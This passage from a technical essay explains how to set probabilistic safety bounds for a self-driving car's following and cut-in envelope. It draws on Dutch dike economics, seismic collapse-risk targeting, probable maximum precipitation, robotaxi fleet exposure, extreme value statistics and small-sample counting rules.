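Van Dantzig tried deliberately pessimistic values for central Holland: a present dike height of 4.25 m with $p_0 = 0.0038$, $\alpha = 2.6$ per meter, $k$ = 42 million guilders per meter, and $V$ = 10 billion guilders, which he doubled to 20 billion to allow for lives and other losses without a price. With an interest rate of 2 percent after subtracting economic growth, the simple formula gives an increase of 2.1 m, to 6.35 m, a height the sea would exceed about once in 62,000 years. His fuller version, which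 accounts for the land slowly sinking relative to the sea, gives 6.73 m. He thought it too gloomy to combine all the worst values and settled on roughly 6 m. Dutch law later required protection only against a 10,000-year water level in the most densely populated areas.

The doubling for human lives was arbitrary. Van Dantzig considered inferring a value from what the state spent on preventing railway and factory accidents, but those sums varied enormously. He concluded that the responsible authorities had to choose the factor, and added that some of their decision already "hides itself behind the selection of these constants". The choice has little effect in this case because, given the logarithm, doubling $V$ again would raise the dike by only 27 cm. This depends on the exponential tail. Where the probability of extremes falls off more slowly, each further reduction in risk costs more than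 the last.

The economist Carel Eijgenraam later objected to the fixed probability. *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" because it returns to the same exceedance probability after every round of dike building, even though the country behind the dikes keeps getting richer. In Eijgenraam's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, the expected yearly loss should stay within a constant range, at least under some conditions, so the probability of flooding has to fall as the potential damage grows. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* develops this into a model for deriving efficient legal standards. Since 2017, Dutch law has limited the probability of flooding itself, with the aim of keeping the annual chance of dying in a flood below 1 in 100,000 for everyone behind a dike.

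For a safety envelope, lost permissiveness replaces construction cost, and the benefit is fewer collisions when someone brakes harder than expected. Nobody has good figures for every term, but even rough ones would show whether a bound is far too low or far too high.

### Fixing the probability of collapse

Earthquake engineers found a different weakness in fixed return periods. In most of the United States, ASCE 7 used to base its earthquake maps on ground shaking with a 2 percent chance of exceedance in 50 years, a return period of 2,475 years. The chance of a building collapsing still varied from place to place, even though the chance of exceeding the design shaking was the same.

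Suppose two towns design their buildings for the shaking they expect once in 2,500 years. For simplicity, assume the buildings collapse at twice that shaking and never at less. Shaking that strong comes every 5,000 years on average in one town and every 20,000 years in the other, so over 50 years a building has a 1 percent chance of collapse in the first town and a 0.25 percent chance in the second. The code treats the towns alike because it is based only on how often the design shaking is exceeded, not on by how much.

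Real buildings have no single shaking level at which they collapse, so engineers combine two curves. One gives $\lambda(a)$, the yearly rate at which shaking exceeds a level $a$. The other gives the probability that a building collapses at that level. The yearly rate of collapse is

$$\lambda_c = \int_0^\infty P(\text{collapse} \mid a)\,\left|d\lambda(a)\right|$$

Engineers calculate a building's collapse risk by multiplying how often each level of shaking happens by the chance that it brings the building down, then adding up the results. Since its 2010 edition, ASCE 7 has set a target of a 1 percent chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 1 in 5,000 a year. It assumes that an ordinary building has a 10 percent chance of collapse at the level of shaking mapped for its site. Engineers adjust the mapped value at each location until the calculated risk meets the target, so the return period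 of the shaking now varies from place to place. Close to some very active faults, mostly in California, the code caps the mapped value because the full value would be so demanding, and allows a higher risk of collapse there.

In the driving version, the braking of the car ahead replaces shaking, and serious injury replaces collapse. Two roads may have the same one-in-a-million braking value even though braking beyond that value is much harder on one of them. A single return period would give both roads the same bound. A target for serious injuries would account for the difference, but it requires an estimate of what happens when braking exceeds the bound, which an RSS proof does not provide.

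### From a physical ceiling to a probability

For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed high-hazard dams and nuclear plants to withstand the flood from the probable maximum precipitation (PMP). The US weather agency NOAA defined the PMP as the greatest depth of rain that is physically possible for a given duration, area, place and time of year. Because dam engineers took this depth to be a limit that nothing could exceed, they long avoided deciding how often an exceedance would be acceptable. The hope of capping braking at 1 g relies on similar reasoning.

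The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound. To make current estimates, practitioners start with a catalog of great storms, decide which could have happened over the watershed, and scale up their rainfall to what the moistest plausible air would have produced. Deciding which storms to include is a matter of judgment, and it affects the estimate more than any other step. For much of the eastern United States, the result depends heavily on how far from its original location practitioners assume one storm could have occurred. That storm dropped 780 mm of rain on Smethport, Pennsylvania, in four and a half hours in 1942, as measured in a mason jar. The committee considers the scaling step a plausible safety factor without a solid scientific basis.

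Actual rainfall has exceeded some of these supposed maximums. The committee therefore recommended redefining PMP as a depth of rain that is very unlikely to be exceeded in any one year, given the climate of a stated period. Unlike a permanent physical ceiling, this estimate can change with the climate because it is tied to a stated period.

This forces someone to state the probability. Rough assessments put the annual chance of exceeding current PMP values at anywhere from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-7}$. The National Academies report this range for locations in the western United States and cite earlier work suggesting that the chance also varies by several orders of magnitude across the rest of the country. Two dams could therefore both meet the "maximum" standard even though one has a thousand times the other's chance of exceedance, a difference that the word "maximum" hid.

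The committee also calculated that at the upper end of the range, $10^{-4}$ a year for every high-hazard dam in the country, roughly two of the little over 16,000 dams would fail catastrophically each year, which society would probably not accept. Yet $10^{-4}$ is also the design figure for British nuclear plants and was the strictest in the old Dutch law for sea and river levels. A probability that sounds very safe for one structure can still mean frequent failures across thousands. At $10^{-6}$, the same dams would suffer one such failure about every 60 years. The committee left the choice to federal and state agencies.

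The National Academies nonetheless call the old standard successful, because failures from floods beyond the design criteria are exceedingly rare. If 16,000 dams had all stood for 75 years at $10^{-4}$ per year, one would expect about 120 such failures; the true expectation would be lower, since many of the dams are younger. So the cautious procedures probably gave most dams better protection than $10^{-4}$, even though the theory behind them was wrong. But an engineer cannot tell from this record which dams are least protected, or whether the margin will last in a warmer climate.

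### Exposure of a robotaxi fleet

Risk grows with the number of cars in a fleet, as it does with the number of dams in a stock. Suppose that in any 10 seconds of driving, a car has a $10^{-8}$ chance that some assumption fails and causes the envelope to fail. A car driven continuously would average $10^9$ seconds, or about 32 years, between failures. A fleet of 3,000 such cars would average one failure about every four days.

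Waymo's fleet is already larger than that. It had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The cars do not run continuously, so miles are a better measure of exposure. Waymo counted 220.6 million driverless miles through March 2026 and 271.3 million through June, or about 3.9 million a week over that quarter. The forecasting site FutureSearch puts the figure at 6 million a week by November 24. California alone accounted for 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, or about 2.5 million a week, according to state data reported by Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Nearly half of those miles were driven without a passenger, but they still count as exposure because an empty car can hit someone.

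At an assumed average of 20 mph, driving 6 million miles a week takes 300,000 hours. With the failure chance of $10^{-8}$ per 10 seconds, about one failure would occur each week. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of the failures hurt anyone.

### From tolerated harm to a rate per encounter

Let $H$ be the tolerated number of serious crashes per mile from all failures of behavioral bounds together. The tolerated exceedance probability for one bound, in one encounter, is

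$$p_i = \frac{w_i H}{n_i q_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the share of the total allotted to bound $i$, $n_i$ is the number of encounters per mile in which that bound matters, and $q_i$ is the chance that an exceedance causes a serious crash. The shares must add up to no more than 1.

One possible starting point for $H$ is the record of human drivers. For its 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Waymo estimates that a typical human driver would have had roughly 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The other numbers in this example are invented to show the method, for the bound on how hard the car ahead brakes:

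| Step | Resulting rate |
|---|---|
| Human benchmark in Atlanta | One serious crash per 4.5 million miles |
| Tolerate a tenth of that from all bounds together | One per 45 million miles |
| Allot a tenth of this to the braking bound | One per 450 million miles |
| One exceedance in 100 causes a serious crash | One exceedance per 4.5 million miles |
| One following encounter per mile | One exceedance per 4.5 million encounters |

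A fleet driving 6 million miles a week would face such braking about 1.3 times a week and have a serious crash because of it about once every 75 weeks. A 99th-percentile bound, such as the edge of a Japanese cut-in range, would be exceeded 45,000 times as often per encounter.

The weakest number in the table is the proportion of exceedances that cause a serious crash, one in 100. If it were one in 10, exceedances would have to be ten times as rare. The proportion also changes with the bound. In the first section's example, a car that kept exactly the gap for 8 m/s² struck the car ahead at about 19 km/h when that car braked at 10 m/s². Such an impact would seldom injure anyone seriously, but harder braking or a higher travelling speed would make it worse. A careful designer would therefore use the earthquake engineers' method and add up the harm over all levels of braking, including cases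 where the car was following at more than the minimum gap.

Adding the rates for separate bounds gives an upper limit on the rate at which at least one bound fails, even if the exceedances are related. But a drunk driver may cut in too closely and then brake too hard, which is more dangerous than either alone. If such combinations are common, a value of $q_i$ estimated from isolated exceedances will be too low.

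The shares need not be equal. Van Dantzig's reasoning suggests being most cautious where caution adds the most safety for the performance lost. If every tail is exponential, the total loss of performance is smallest when each bound's share of the harm is proportional to the performance lost by tightening it one unit, divided by its tail's decay rate. A bound should therefore get a larger share if tightening it greatly reduces performance. Sideways drift is an example, since a slightly stricter assumption can stop cars from passing one another in adjacent lanes. At city speeds, raising the bound on the front car's braking from 8 to 12 m/s² adds only about 4 m to the gap needed between cars, so a designer can make its exceedances very rare with little loss of performance.

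The same conversion works for a language model's filter, with requests in place of encounters. If a service handles 100 million requests a day and its filter lets through one dangerous answer per 100 million requests, about one will get through each day. This estimate applies to ordinary use, not to attackers.

### Whether the target should tighten as the fleet grows

If the crash rate per mile is fixed, the number of crashes grows with the fleet. Eijgenraam's argument about dikes would suggest holding the expected yearly loss steady instead. Waymo's weekly mileage rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, so keeping the weekly number of failures constant would have required cutting the rate per mile by about a third.

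A good reason not to apply this rule mechanically to cars is that a robotaxi trip often replaces one with a human driver, whereas another dam adds a new hazard. Waymo found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over 270 million miles. As long as robotaxis are that much safer than the drivers they replace, a growing fleet can have more crashes of its own while total injuries on the road fall. On that view, it is better to limit a passenger's risk per mile. The argument is weaker for empty miles, since many of them replace no human trip.

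Regulators also respond to the number of incidents and how similar they are. The recall documents that Rivers describes list eleven cases of Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, 2026, with no collisions or injuries. California banned the cars from its freeways within days of the last three. These were errors in the cars' own driving, so they aren't evidence of how often other people exceed a bound, but they show that a company can lose permission to operate on freeways even when no one is hurt. The cars drove around 6 million miles a week, so eleven incidents in 40 days is about one per 3 million miles of all driving, though the rate per freeway mile is higher. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 250 years to drive 3 million miles.

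## Extrapolating beyond the largest observation

In the invented example above, the target was one exceedance of the braking bound per 4.5 million encounters, or one per 7.2 million km at one encounter per mile. Suppose a company has recorded the cars ahead of its vehicles over 100,000 km. Drivers exceed the hardest braking in those recordings roughly once per 100,000 km, about 70 times too often, so the bound that meets the target is probably harder braking than any the company has recorded. Extreme value statistics is a set of methods for estimating how much harder. It uses only the largest observations, because gentle braking is poor evidence about emergency stops, and it rests on two theorems about the shapes that the tails of distributions tend to have.

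### The two limit theorems

The older theorem concerns maxima. Cut the recordings into blocks of equal length and keep only the hardest braking in each block. The central limit theorem makes averages of many independent observations approximately normal, almost regardless of where the observations came from, and *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) describes the theorem for maxima as its counterpart. Let $M_n$ be the largest of $n$ independent observations from one distribution. If the distribution of $M_n$, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches any limit other than a single fixed value as $n$ grows, that limit has the form

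$$G(z) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

wherever the square bracket is positive. This is the generalized extreme value distribution. The parameter $\mu$ sets its location, $\sigma$ its spread, and the shape parameter $\xi$ how quickly the tail thins out. For $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $\exp(-e^{-(z-\mu)/\sigma})$. The "if" is part of the theorem, as *Treatment Effects in Extreme Regimes* (2023) states it, though most familiar continuous distributions meet the condition.

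Block maxima waste data. If one block contains two emergency stops, the analyst throws the milder one away, even if it was harder than anything in the other blocks. A theorem from the 1970s avoids this by keeping every observation above a high threshold $u$. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give it in this form: as $u$ rises, the amount by which an observation $Y$ exceeds it approximately follows

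$$\Pr(Y - u > x \mid Y > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

or $e^{-x/\sigma_u}$ when $\xi = 0$. This is the generalized Pareto distribution, and its $\xi$ is the same as in the formula for maxima. The scale $\sigma_u$ depends on the threshold.

If the generalized Pareto distribution holds exactly above a threshold $u$, it also holds above any higher threshold $v$, with the same $\xi$ and with $\sigma_v = \sigma_u + \xi(v-u)$. An analyst can therefore fit the curve to braking between 4 and 7 m/s² and extend it to 9 m/s², provided that 4 m/s² is a high enough threshold for the approximation to be good. The theorem guarantees that such a threshold exists but gives no way to find it.

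### What the sign of ξ means

The sign of $\xi$ determines how much harder the braking gets each time one looks for an event ten times rarer.

- If $\xi$ is negative, each tenfold step adds less than the one before, and the tail ends at $u - \sigma_u/\xi$.
- If $\xi$ is zero, each step adds the same amount, about $2.3\,\sigma_u$. The sea levels that van Dantzig used at Hook of Holland follow this pattern.
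- If $\xi$ is positive, each step adds more than the one before, without end. At $\xi \ge 1$ even the average is infinite, and Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan (2024), in *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory*, consider no statistical guarantee feasible.

Braking data should have a negative $\xi$ because tire grip is limited. But some distributions with $\xi = 0$ also have a finite upper limit, and *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain* (2013) deals with these.

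### Choosing the variable and separating events

An analyst first has to decide what to measure. For a braking bound, the average deceleration of the car ahead over the whole stop would match the RSS formula better than the more obvious choice, its peak deceleration in each braking maneuver. The formula assumes constant braking until the car stops, so a peak of 9 m/s² that lasts a fifth of a second makes less difference than its size suggests. A measure of how close two cars came to colliding would be a poor substitute, although researchers use such measures to predict crashes from near misses. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points out that a risky situation which never develops into a conflict does not enter the tail. Such data would therefore omit a full emergency stop with nobody close behind.

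Data cleaning can remove extremes before anyone looks for them. Sokolov, Imran and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Predictive Real-Time Traffic Signal Information*, fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the driving of 121 people in San Jose. To reduce sensor noise, they cut the accelerations to a range from −6 to 4 m/s² and then smoothed out spikes. To test whether a display of traffic-light timing made people drive more gently, they compared the braking level that drivers exceeded once every 24 seconds (2.26 m/s² with the display and 2.31 without). The cleaning may do little harm at that level, but it would treat a genuine stop at 8 m/s² as noise, so the same fit should not be extrapolated to a safety bound.

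The next step is to group the readings into separate events. A sensor that takes ten readings a second may record 20 values above the threshold in one emergency stop. Counting them as 20 events overstates both how often drivers brake hard and how much evidence there is. The usual remedy is to keep only the peak of each cluster. Speers, Randell and colleagues did this with North Sea waves in *Estimating Metocean Environments Associated with Extreme Structural Response* (2024), reducing 124,671 records to 2,462 storm peaks.

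Separate stops can also come in clusters, as when one driver's braking forces the next three to brake. Statisticians measure this clustering with the extremal index $\theta$, which is 1 divided by the average cluster size, so clusters of four give $\theta = 0.25$. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, dependence between successive observations hardly affected the choice of threshold, but it strongly biased estimates of the return level (the value exceeded on average once per return period) unless the analysis accounted for it.

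### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too low, ordinary braking shapes the fitted curve, so the extrapolation describes ordinary drivers, but if it is too high, only a handful of observations remain. Analysts often set the threshold by rule of thumb. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, list studies that kept the top 5, 10 or 12 percent of the data. Belzile and Davison object to any fixed percentage, because the theorem requires the share to shrink as the sample grows. They also suggest keeping at least 20 observations above the threshold.

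They reviewed more than 40 procedures and applied most of them to summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. Procedures that fitted both parameters of the generalized Pareto distribution chose thresholds from 14 to 53 mm a day, which left 663 to 34 observations above the threshold. Their estimates of the 100-year rainfall still stayed between 108 and 125 mm. Procedures that assume a positive $\xi$, most of them based on Hill's estimator, gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm. The lowest is clearly too low, since about 45 days in those 139 summers had more than 48 mm of rain. Hill's estimator is unsuitable for braking in any case, because it assumes the tail has no upper limit.

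The agreement among the first group is encouraging, but the test was easy because a 100-year value lies within the span of a 139-year record. The company with 100,000 km of recordings has to extrapolate about 70 times beyond its record.

Recent research has tried to automate the choice of threshold. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) proposes choosing the threshold at which the quantiles of the data best match those of the fitted curve, averaged over many resampled versions of the data. When Belzile and Davison applied this method to the Padua rainfall data, it chose the lowest threshold they offered it. Many other automatic methods also chose the lowest threshold in their simulations, although the most accurate answer usually came from a threshold between the 87th and 90th percentiles. A method that gives more weight to the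 largest observations and another that averages the results from many thresholds did reasonably well, but no method was best for every distribution.

Yue and colleagues instead estimate the threshold along with the model's other parameters. Their model uses an ordinary distribution for everyday conflicts and a generalized Pareto distribution for the tail, and the threshold between them varies with traffic conditions. At three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, this model predicted crashes better than models whose thresholds were chosen from graphs or by regression. According to Belzile and Davison, the drawback is that everyday observations can have too much influence on where the tail begins because they far outnumber extreme ones.

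They conclude that the change from ordinary to extreme is usually gradual, so there is no "correct threshold" to find. A designer can still show how the return level changes over a range of plausible thresholds. The choice of threshold hardly matters if the return level changes by 0.2 m/s², but if it changes by 3 m/s², the bound depends mainly on the analyst's judgment, and an assessor should know that.

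### Fitting, checking and computing the return level

Most software estimates $\sigma$ and $\xi$ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the pair of values that makes the recorded excesses most probable. Suppose the company sets its threshold at 4 m/s² and finds the following (all of these numbers are invented):

- Braking exceeds 4 m/s² once per 1,000 km, so its recordings contain about 100 such events.
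- The fitted scale is $\sigma = 0.8$ m/s².
- The fitted shape is $\xi = -0.1$.

A simple check is to plot the mean excess, the average amount by which observations above a threshold exceed it, against the threshold. For a generalized Pareto tail with $\xi < 1$, the mean excess equals $\sigma_v/(1-\xi)$ and the plot is a straight line. In the example, braking above 4 m/s² should exceed that threshold by 0.73 m/s² on average, braking above 6 by 0.55, and braking above 8 by 0.36. If the plot bends upward at the right, some drivers do not follow the fitted curve. Analysts also plot the quantiles of the data against those of the model, and the points should fall along the diagonal.

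These checks only test the curve where there are data. A stricter test is to fit early observations and predict later ones. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan did this with the response times of a program that applies photo filters. From the first 419 times, they estimated return levels for the next 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 requests as 16.0, 16.3, 16.5 and 16.9 seconds. The slowest responses were 16.7, 16.7, 16.8 and 17.2 seconds. All four were higher than predicted, which is weak evidence of bias because the four periods overlap and the largest of $m$ observations exceeds the $m$-observation return level about 63 percent of the time. All four were also inside the 95 percent intervals or at their edge.

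Their broader results were weaker. By their criteria, the method accurately predicted the worst case 75 percent of the time for neural networks in use and 57 percent of the time for four common training algorithms. The theory should suit these computer programs, which ran on randomly generated inputs, better than it suits drivers.

The return level follows from the fitted curve. If $\lambda$ is the number of events above $u$ per kilometer, the expected number above a level $x$ in $N$ kilometers is $\lambda N\,[1 + \xi(x-u)/\sigma]^{-1/\xi}$. Setting this to 1 and solving for $x$ gives

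$$x_N = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(\lambda N)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

or $x_N = u + \sigma\ln(\lambda N)$ when $\xi = 0$. For a million kilometers, $\lambda N$ is 1,000, and $1{,}000^{-0.1}$ is 0.501. The return level is therefore $4 + 8 \times (1 - 0.501)$, or about 8.0 m/s². For a billion kilometers it is about 10.0 m/s². The fitted limit, which no braking should ever exceed, is $4 + 0.8/0.1 = 12$ m/s².

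The table compares these values with two other tails that have the same threshold, frequency and scale:

| Return period | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 7.0 m/s² | 7.7 m/s² | 8.7 m/s² |
| 1 million km | 8.0 m/s² | 9.5 m/s² | 12.0 m/s² |
| 1 billion km | 10.0 m/s² | 15.1 m/s² | 27.8 m/s² |

The three tails are fairly close within the length of the recordings, but at a billion kilometers they differ by a factor of nearly three, so an error in the fitted $\xi$ matters far more there. The last value, almost 3 g, is impossible for an ordinary car.

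With $\xi = -0.1$, the target of one exceedance per 7.2 million km gives a bound of about 8.7 m/s². In the earlier 50 km/h example, this bound requires a gap of 14.6 m. Tightening the target from one exceedance per million kilometers to one per billion would add only about 2.4 m to the gap.

### Where drivers depart from the theory

The theorems assume independent observations from a single, unchanging distribution, and driving data meet none of these conditions exactly. Keeping only the highest value in each cluster reduces dependence between neighboring events but doesn't address repeated observations of the same people. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (Huang, Zhang and Peng, 2018) uses 161,009 car-following episodes collected from 98 instrumented sedans. Those episodes provide plenty of evidence about how the sedans' drivers behave, but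 very little about the most aggressive driver in 10,000. Recording the cars ahead captures more drivers because the car in front keeps changing, although the roads and weather may not.

Stationarity, the assumption that the process producing the data does not change over time, sometimes fails predictably, since rain and traffic vary by season and hour. Belzile and Davison used only July to September in Padua for this reason. A designer can likewise fit wet and dry roads separately or let the parameters depend on the weather, but either approach divides data that were already scarce. Unpredictable changes in the vehicles themselves are harder to handle because earlier recordings don't reflect them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) discusses automatic emergency braking that activates when there is no hazard.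 As more cars carry such systems, sudden stops could become more common even if people drive the same way. A billion-kilometer return level describes how often an event would happen under the conditions in which the company collected its data, and those conditions may change before a fleet covers that distance, which can take years.

Mixed populations are probably the most serious problem. Most hard braking comes from attentive drivers who misjudge a gap slightly. Distracted drivers notice late and brake harder, and panicking drivers may press the pedal fully. Suppose the fitted tail in the example is exactly right for everyone except panicking drivers, who appear once per 500,000 km and whose braking is spread evenly between 8 and 11 m/s². The recordings then have an 82 percent chance of containing no panic stop, in which case every check would look fine. The fitted tail predicts braking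 above 10 m/s² about once per billion kilometers, but it would actually happen about once per 1.5 million, nearly 700 times as often.

The limit theorem still holds for such a mixture, but only above a threshold high enough to exclude nearly all ordinary braking. With 100,000 km of recordings, hardly any data would remain. If the company can identify the groups, for example from video, it can estimate each group's frequency and tail and add up the results. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, 2018) used a driving simulator to build differences between drivers and roads into an extreme value model. This works only for groups that appear in the data, so the company needs another source, such as crash records, for any others.

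The approximation can also improve very slowly as the threshold rises. The normal distribution has no upper limit, and the theoretical $\xi$ for its tail is zero. But Belzile and Davison note that the tail approaches this value so slowly that fits to normal data practically always give a negative $\xi$. Their formula gives an effective shape of about −0.13 at the 99th percentile and still −0.04 at the one-in-a-million level. The company's fitted value of −0.1, and the resulting limit of 12 m/s², could therefore have come from a distribution with no limit. Belzile and Davison are generally not very concerned about this, because the curve may still be accurate at the levels people need, but it is a good reason not to treat the fitted limit as a real one.

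### Building in a physical limit

Estimates of upper limits in other fields can also be very uncertain or too low. *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to very long human lives and estimates a maximum of about 128 years, but the upper confidence bound is so much higher that the data can hardly rule out any higher limit. *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) repeatedly draws 100 values from a distribution with an upper limit of exactly 5. The median fitted limit is 4.70, and the lowest is 2.83, which 1.5 percent of observations exceed.

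An analyst who ignores physics can also err in the other direction. Huang and colleagues calculated a personal braking limit for each driver, the deceleration that the driver exceeded only 2.5 percent of the time, and fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to these limits. The limits averaged 2.8 m/s² on highways and 2.6 m/s² on local roads, and the fitted $\xi$ was about 0.17 for both road types. Taken literally, the highway fit implies that one driver in roughly 7,000 has a personal limit above 12 m/s², about the most that modern cars can manage. The limit theorem does not justify this extrapolation, because these values are percentiles, not maxima. Huang and colleagues wanted to describe typical driving so that automated cars could fit in with it, and the far tail does not matter for that purpose.

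If the physical limit $L$ is known, the simplest correction is to use whichever is lower, the return level or $L$. This removes impossible values such as 27.8 m/s² but leaves the rest of the curve unchanged. A more thorough approach is to make the fitted tail end at $L$ by requiring

$$\xi = -\frac{\sigma}{L-u}$$

so that only $\sigma$ remains to be estimated. With $L = 12$ and $u = 4$, a scale of 0.8 gives $\xi = -0.1$, as in the example, and a scale of 1.0 gives −0.125. A third option is to let the tail follow its own course and then cut it off abruptly. *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (2017) uses such a truncated distribution for earthquakes at Groningen in the Netherlands and estimates the cutoff from the data.

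For braking, whether the curve should end gradually or abruptly depends on how often stops come close to the limit $L$. With $\xi = -0.1$, such stops are extremely rare, and braking in the example exceeds 11 m/s² only about once per trillion kilometers. But someone who slams on the brakes uses all the grip the tires have, and anti-lock brakes hold the car near that point. Extreme stops may therefore cluster just below the limit. If they do, a curve that thins out smoothly toward $L$ would underestimate how often the most important events occur, and the designer should use $L$ itself as the bound.

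$L$ has to be a limit for the vehicles on the road, including those with unusual brakes or tires. A return level above the physical limit can be lowered to that limit, but a fitted limit below the physical one is not a reason to lower the bound.

### Several variables at once

An envelope usually depends on more than one aspect of other people's behavior, such as the gap, closing speed and sideways speed in a cut-in. Setting each to its own rare value produces a combination with no definite return period, even though it seems cautious. Ross, Astrup and colleagues (2018), in *On environmental contours for marine and coastal design*, give the example of an offshore structure designed for the 100-year wave height, wind speed and current together. If the three always peak together, this combination has a probability of 1 in 100 a year. If they are independent, the probability is 1 in a million.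 The actual probability lies between these, and allowing for this typically reduces the design forces by 5 to 40 percent. Ewans and Jonathan (2012), in *Evaluating Environmental Joint Extremes for the Offshore Industry*, observe that design criteria have often relied on fairly arbitrary combinations of separately estimated extremes, some of them recommended in official guidelines.

Estimating each variable's extreme separately can also miss the worst case. Some floating structures move most when waves arrive at a particular interval, which need not be an extreme one. When Ross and colleagues simulated the vertical motion of one such structure, some of its 100-year maximums occurred in seas milder than the 20-year conditions.

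Something similar can happen on a street. Suppose a car is 40 m away at 50 km/h, and a pedestrian sets off from 2 m beside its 3 m lane. Running at 8.24 m/s, the fastest crossing in the Aachen video, the pedestrian clears the lane in 0.6 seconds, well before the car arrives. Walking at 1.4 m/s, the same person is still in the lane when the car arrives after 2.9 seconds. A checker has to test every speed up to the bound, because testing only the maximum would miss this danger.

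For two or more variables, there is no single value with a given return period. One can raise the wave height a little and lower the wind speed so that the chance of exceeding both remains the same. The possible combinations form a curve, and offshore engineers call such curves environmental contours. The most common way to draw one, known as IFORM, has five steps:

1. Fit a distribution to one variable, such as wave height, and another to the second variable for each value of the first.
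2. Use these distributions to convert every pair of values into two independent standard normal variables.
3. In the new coordinates, draw a circle with radius $\beta = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/(mT))$, where $m$ is the number of storms a year, $T$ is the return period in years and $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution.
4. Convert the circle back into wave heights and the other variable.
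5. Calculate the load on the structure at points along the resulting curve and design for the worst.

With the 73 storms a year in the data of Speers and colleagues and a return period of 1,000 years, the radius is about 4.19. On average, about 11 storms in 1,000 years fall outside the circle, but only one falls beyond any given straight line that touches it. The return period applies to that line, so IFORM assumes that the boundary between safe and dangerous conditions is straight in the new coordinates. This overstates the risk if the dangerous region curves away from the circle and understates it if the region wraps around the circle.

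How much this matters depends on the structure. For four types of load and motion, Ross and colleagues found that the contour method underestimated the 100-year value by 1 to 9 percent. Speers and colleagues tested three simple poles: one uniform, one with extra resistance to waves just above sea level, and one with extra resistance near the seabed. Of the three contours that fitted the wave data best, two underestimated the load on the pole with extra resistance near the seabed, though both gave high or nearly accurate estimates for the other two poles. A contour describes only the sea, so it can't account for what the structure is sensitive to. Speers and colleagues recommend simulating the sea and the structure together and estimating the extreme load directly. Ross and colleagues still see a use for contours early in a project, when engineers know little about the structure.

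The direct method is easy to apply to following distance because the RSS formula already combines the variables into one number. For every recorded stop, the company can calculate the gap that its own car would have needed, then apply the threshold procedure to those gaps. Speed and braking then enter only in combinations that occurred, so the company doesn't have to pair the fastest car with the hardest braking. The answer depends on the company's own response time and brakes, so if either changes, the company has to redo the calculation, but it can reuse the recordings.

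## How much error small samples leave

The braking bounds in the previous section were calculated as if σ and ξ, the parameters of a curve fitted to about 100 hard stops, were exact. Both are estimates, and another 100,000 km of recordings would give different values. The size of the error depends on how many stops the company recorded and how far the analyst trusts the curve. An analyst who doesn't trust it at all can still get a guarantee by counting the recorded stops.

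### Guarantees from counting alone

Suppose a company has recorded $n$ stops and is about to observe one more. If the stops are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, each of the $n+1$ stops has the same chance of being the hardest. The new stop is therefore harder than all the earlier ones with probability $1/(n+1)$, whatever the distribution. For the 328 cases in the Aachen video, that is 1 in 329, whereas the target in the invented example was 1 in 4.5 million.

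The figure of $1/(n+1)$ is an average over all the samples the company might have drawn. Drivers will seldom exceed the maximum of a sample that happens to include an emergency stop, but they will often exceed the maximum of a sample of gentle braking. The company can't tell which kind of sample it has, and a statement of confidence accounts for that uncertainty.

Suppose a designer fixes a bound in advance and then finds no exceedances in $n$ stops. If the true chance of an exceedance is $p$ per stop, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this is still at least 5 percent is

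$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 328 stops with no exceedance, the true rate could still be about one in 110.

Wilks's rule applies when the designer uses the sample maximum as the bound. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026), which still uses the method as a benchmark, dates it to 1941. Let $\gamma$ be the share of all stops that the bound should cover. The maximum fails to cover that share only if all $n$ recorded stops fall within the gentlest share $\gamma$ of the distribution. This has probability $\gamma^n$, so the confidence is $1-\gamma^n$. To cover 95 percent of stops with 95 percent confidence, the designer needs 59 recorded stops. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) gives sample sizes of 90 for 95 percent coverage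 with 99 percent confidence, and 459 when both are 99 percent.

With 328 observations, the maximum covers about 99.1 percent of cases with 95 percent confidence. The next table shows how many observations stricter targets need, and how long a drone would have to film to collect them at the Aachen rate:

| Share of cases allowed beyond the maximum | Observations needed for 95% confidence | Filming time |
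|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Half an hour |
| 1% | 299 | Under 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 27 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | About 3 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | About 300 years |

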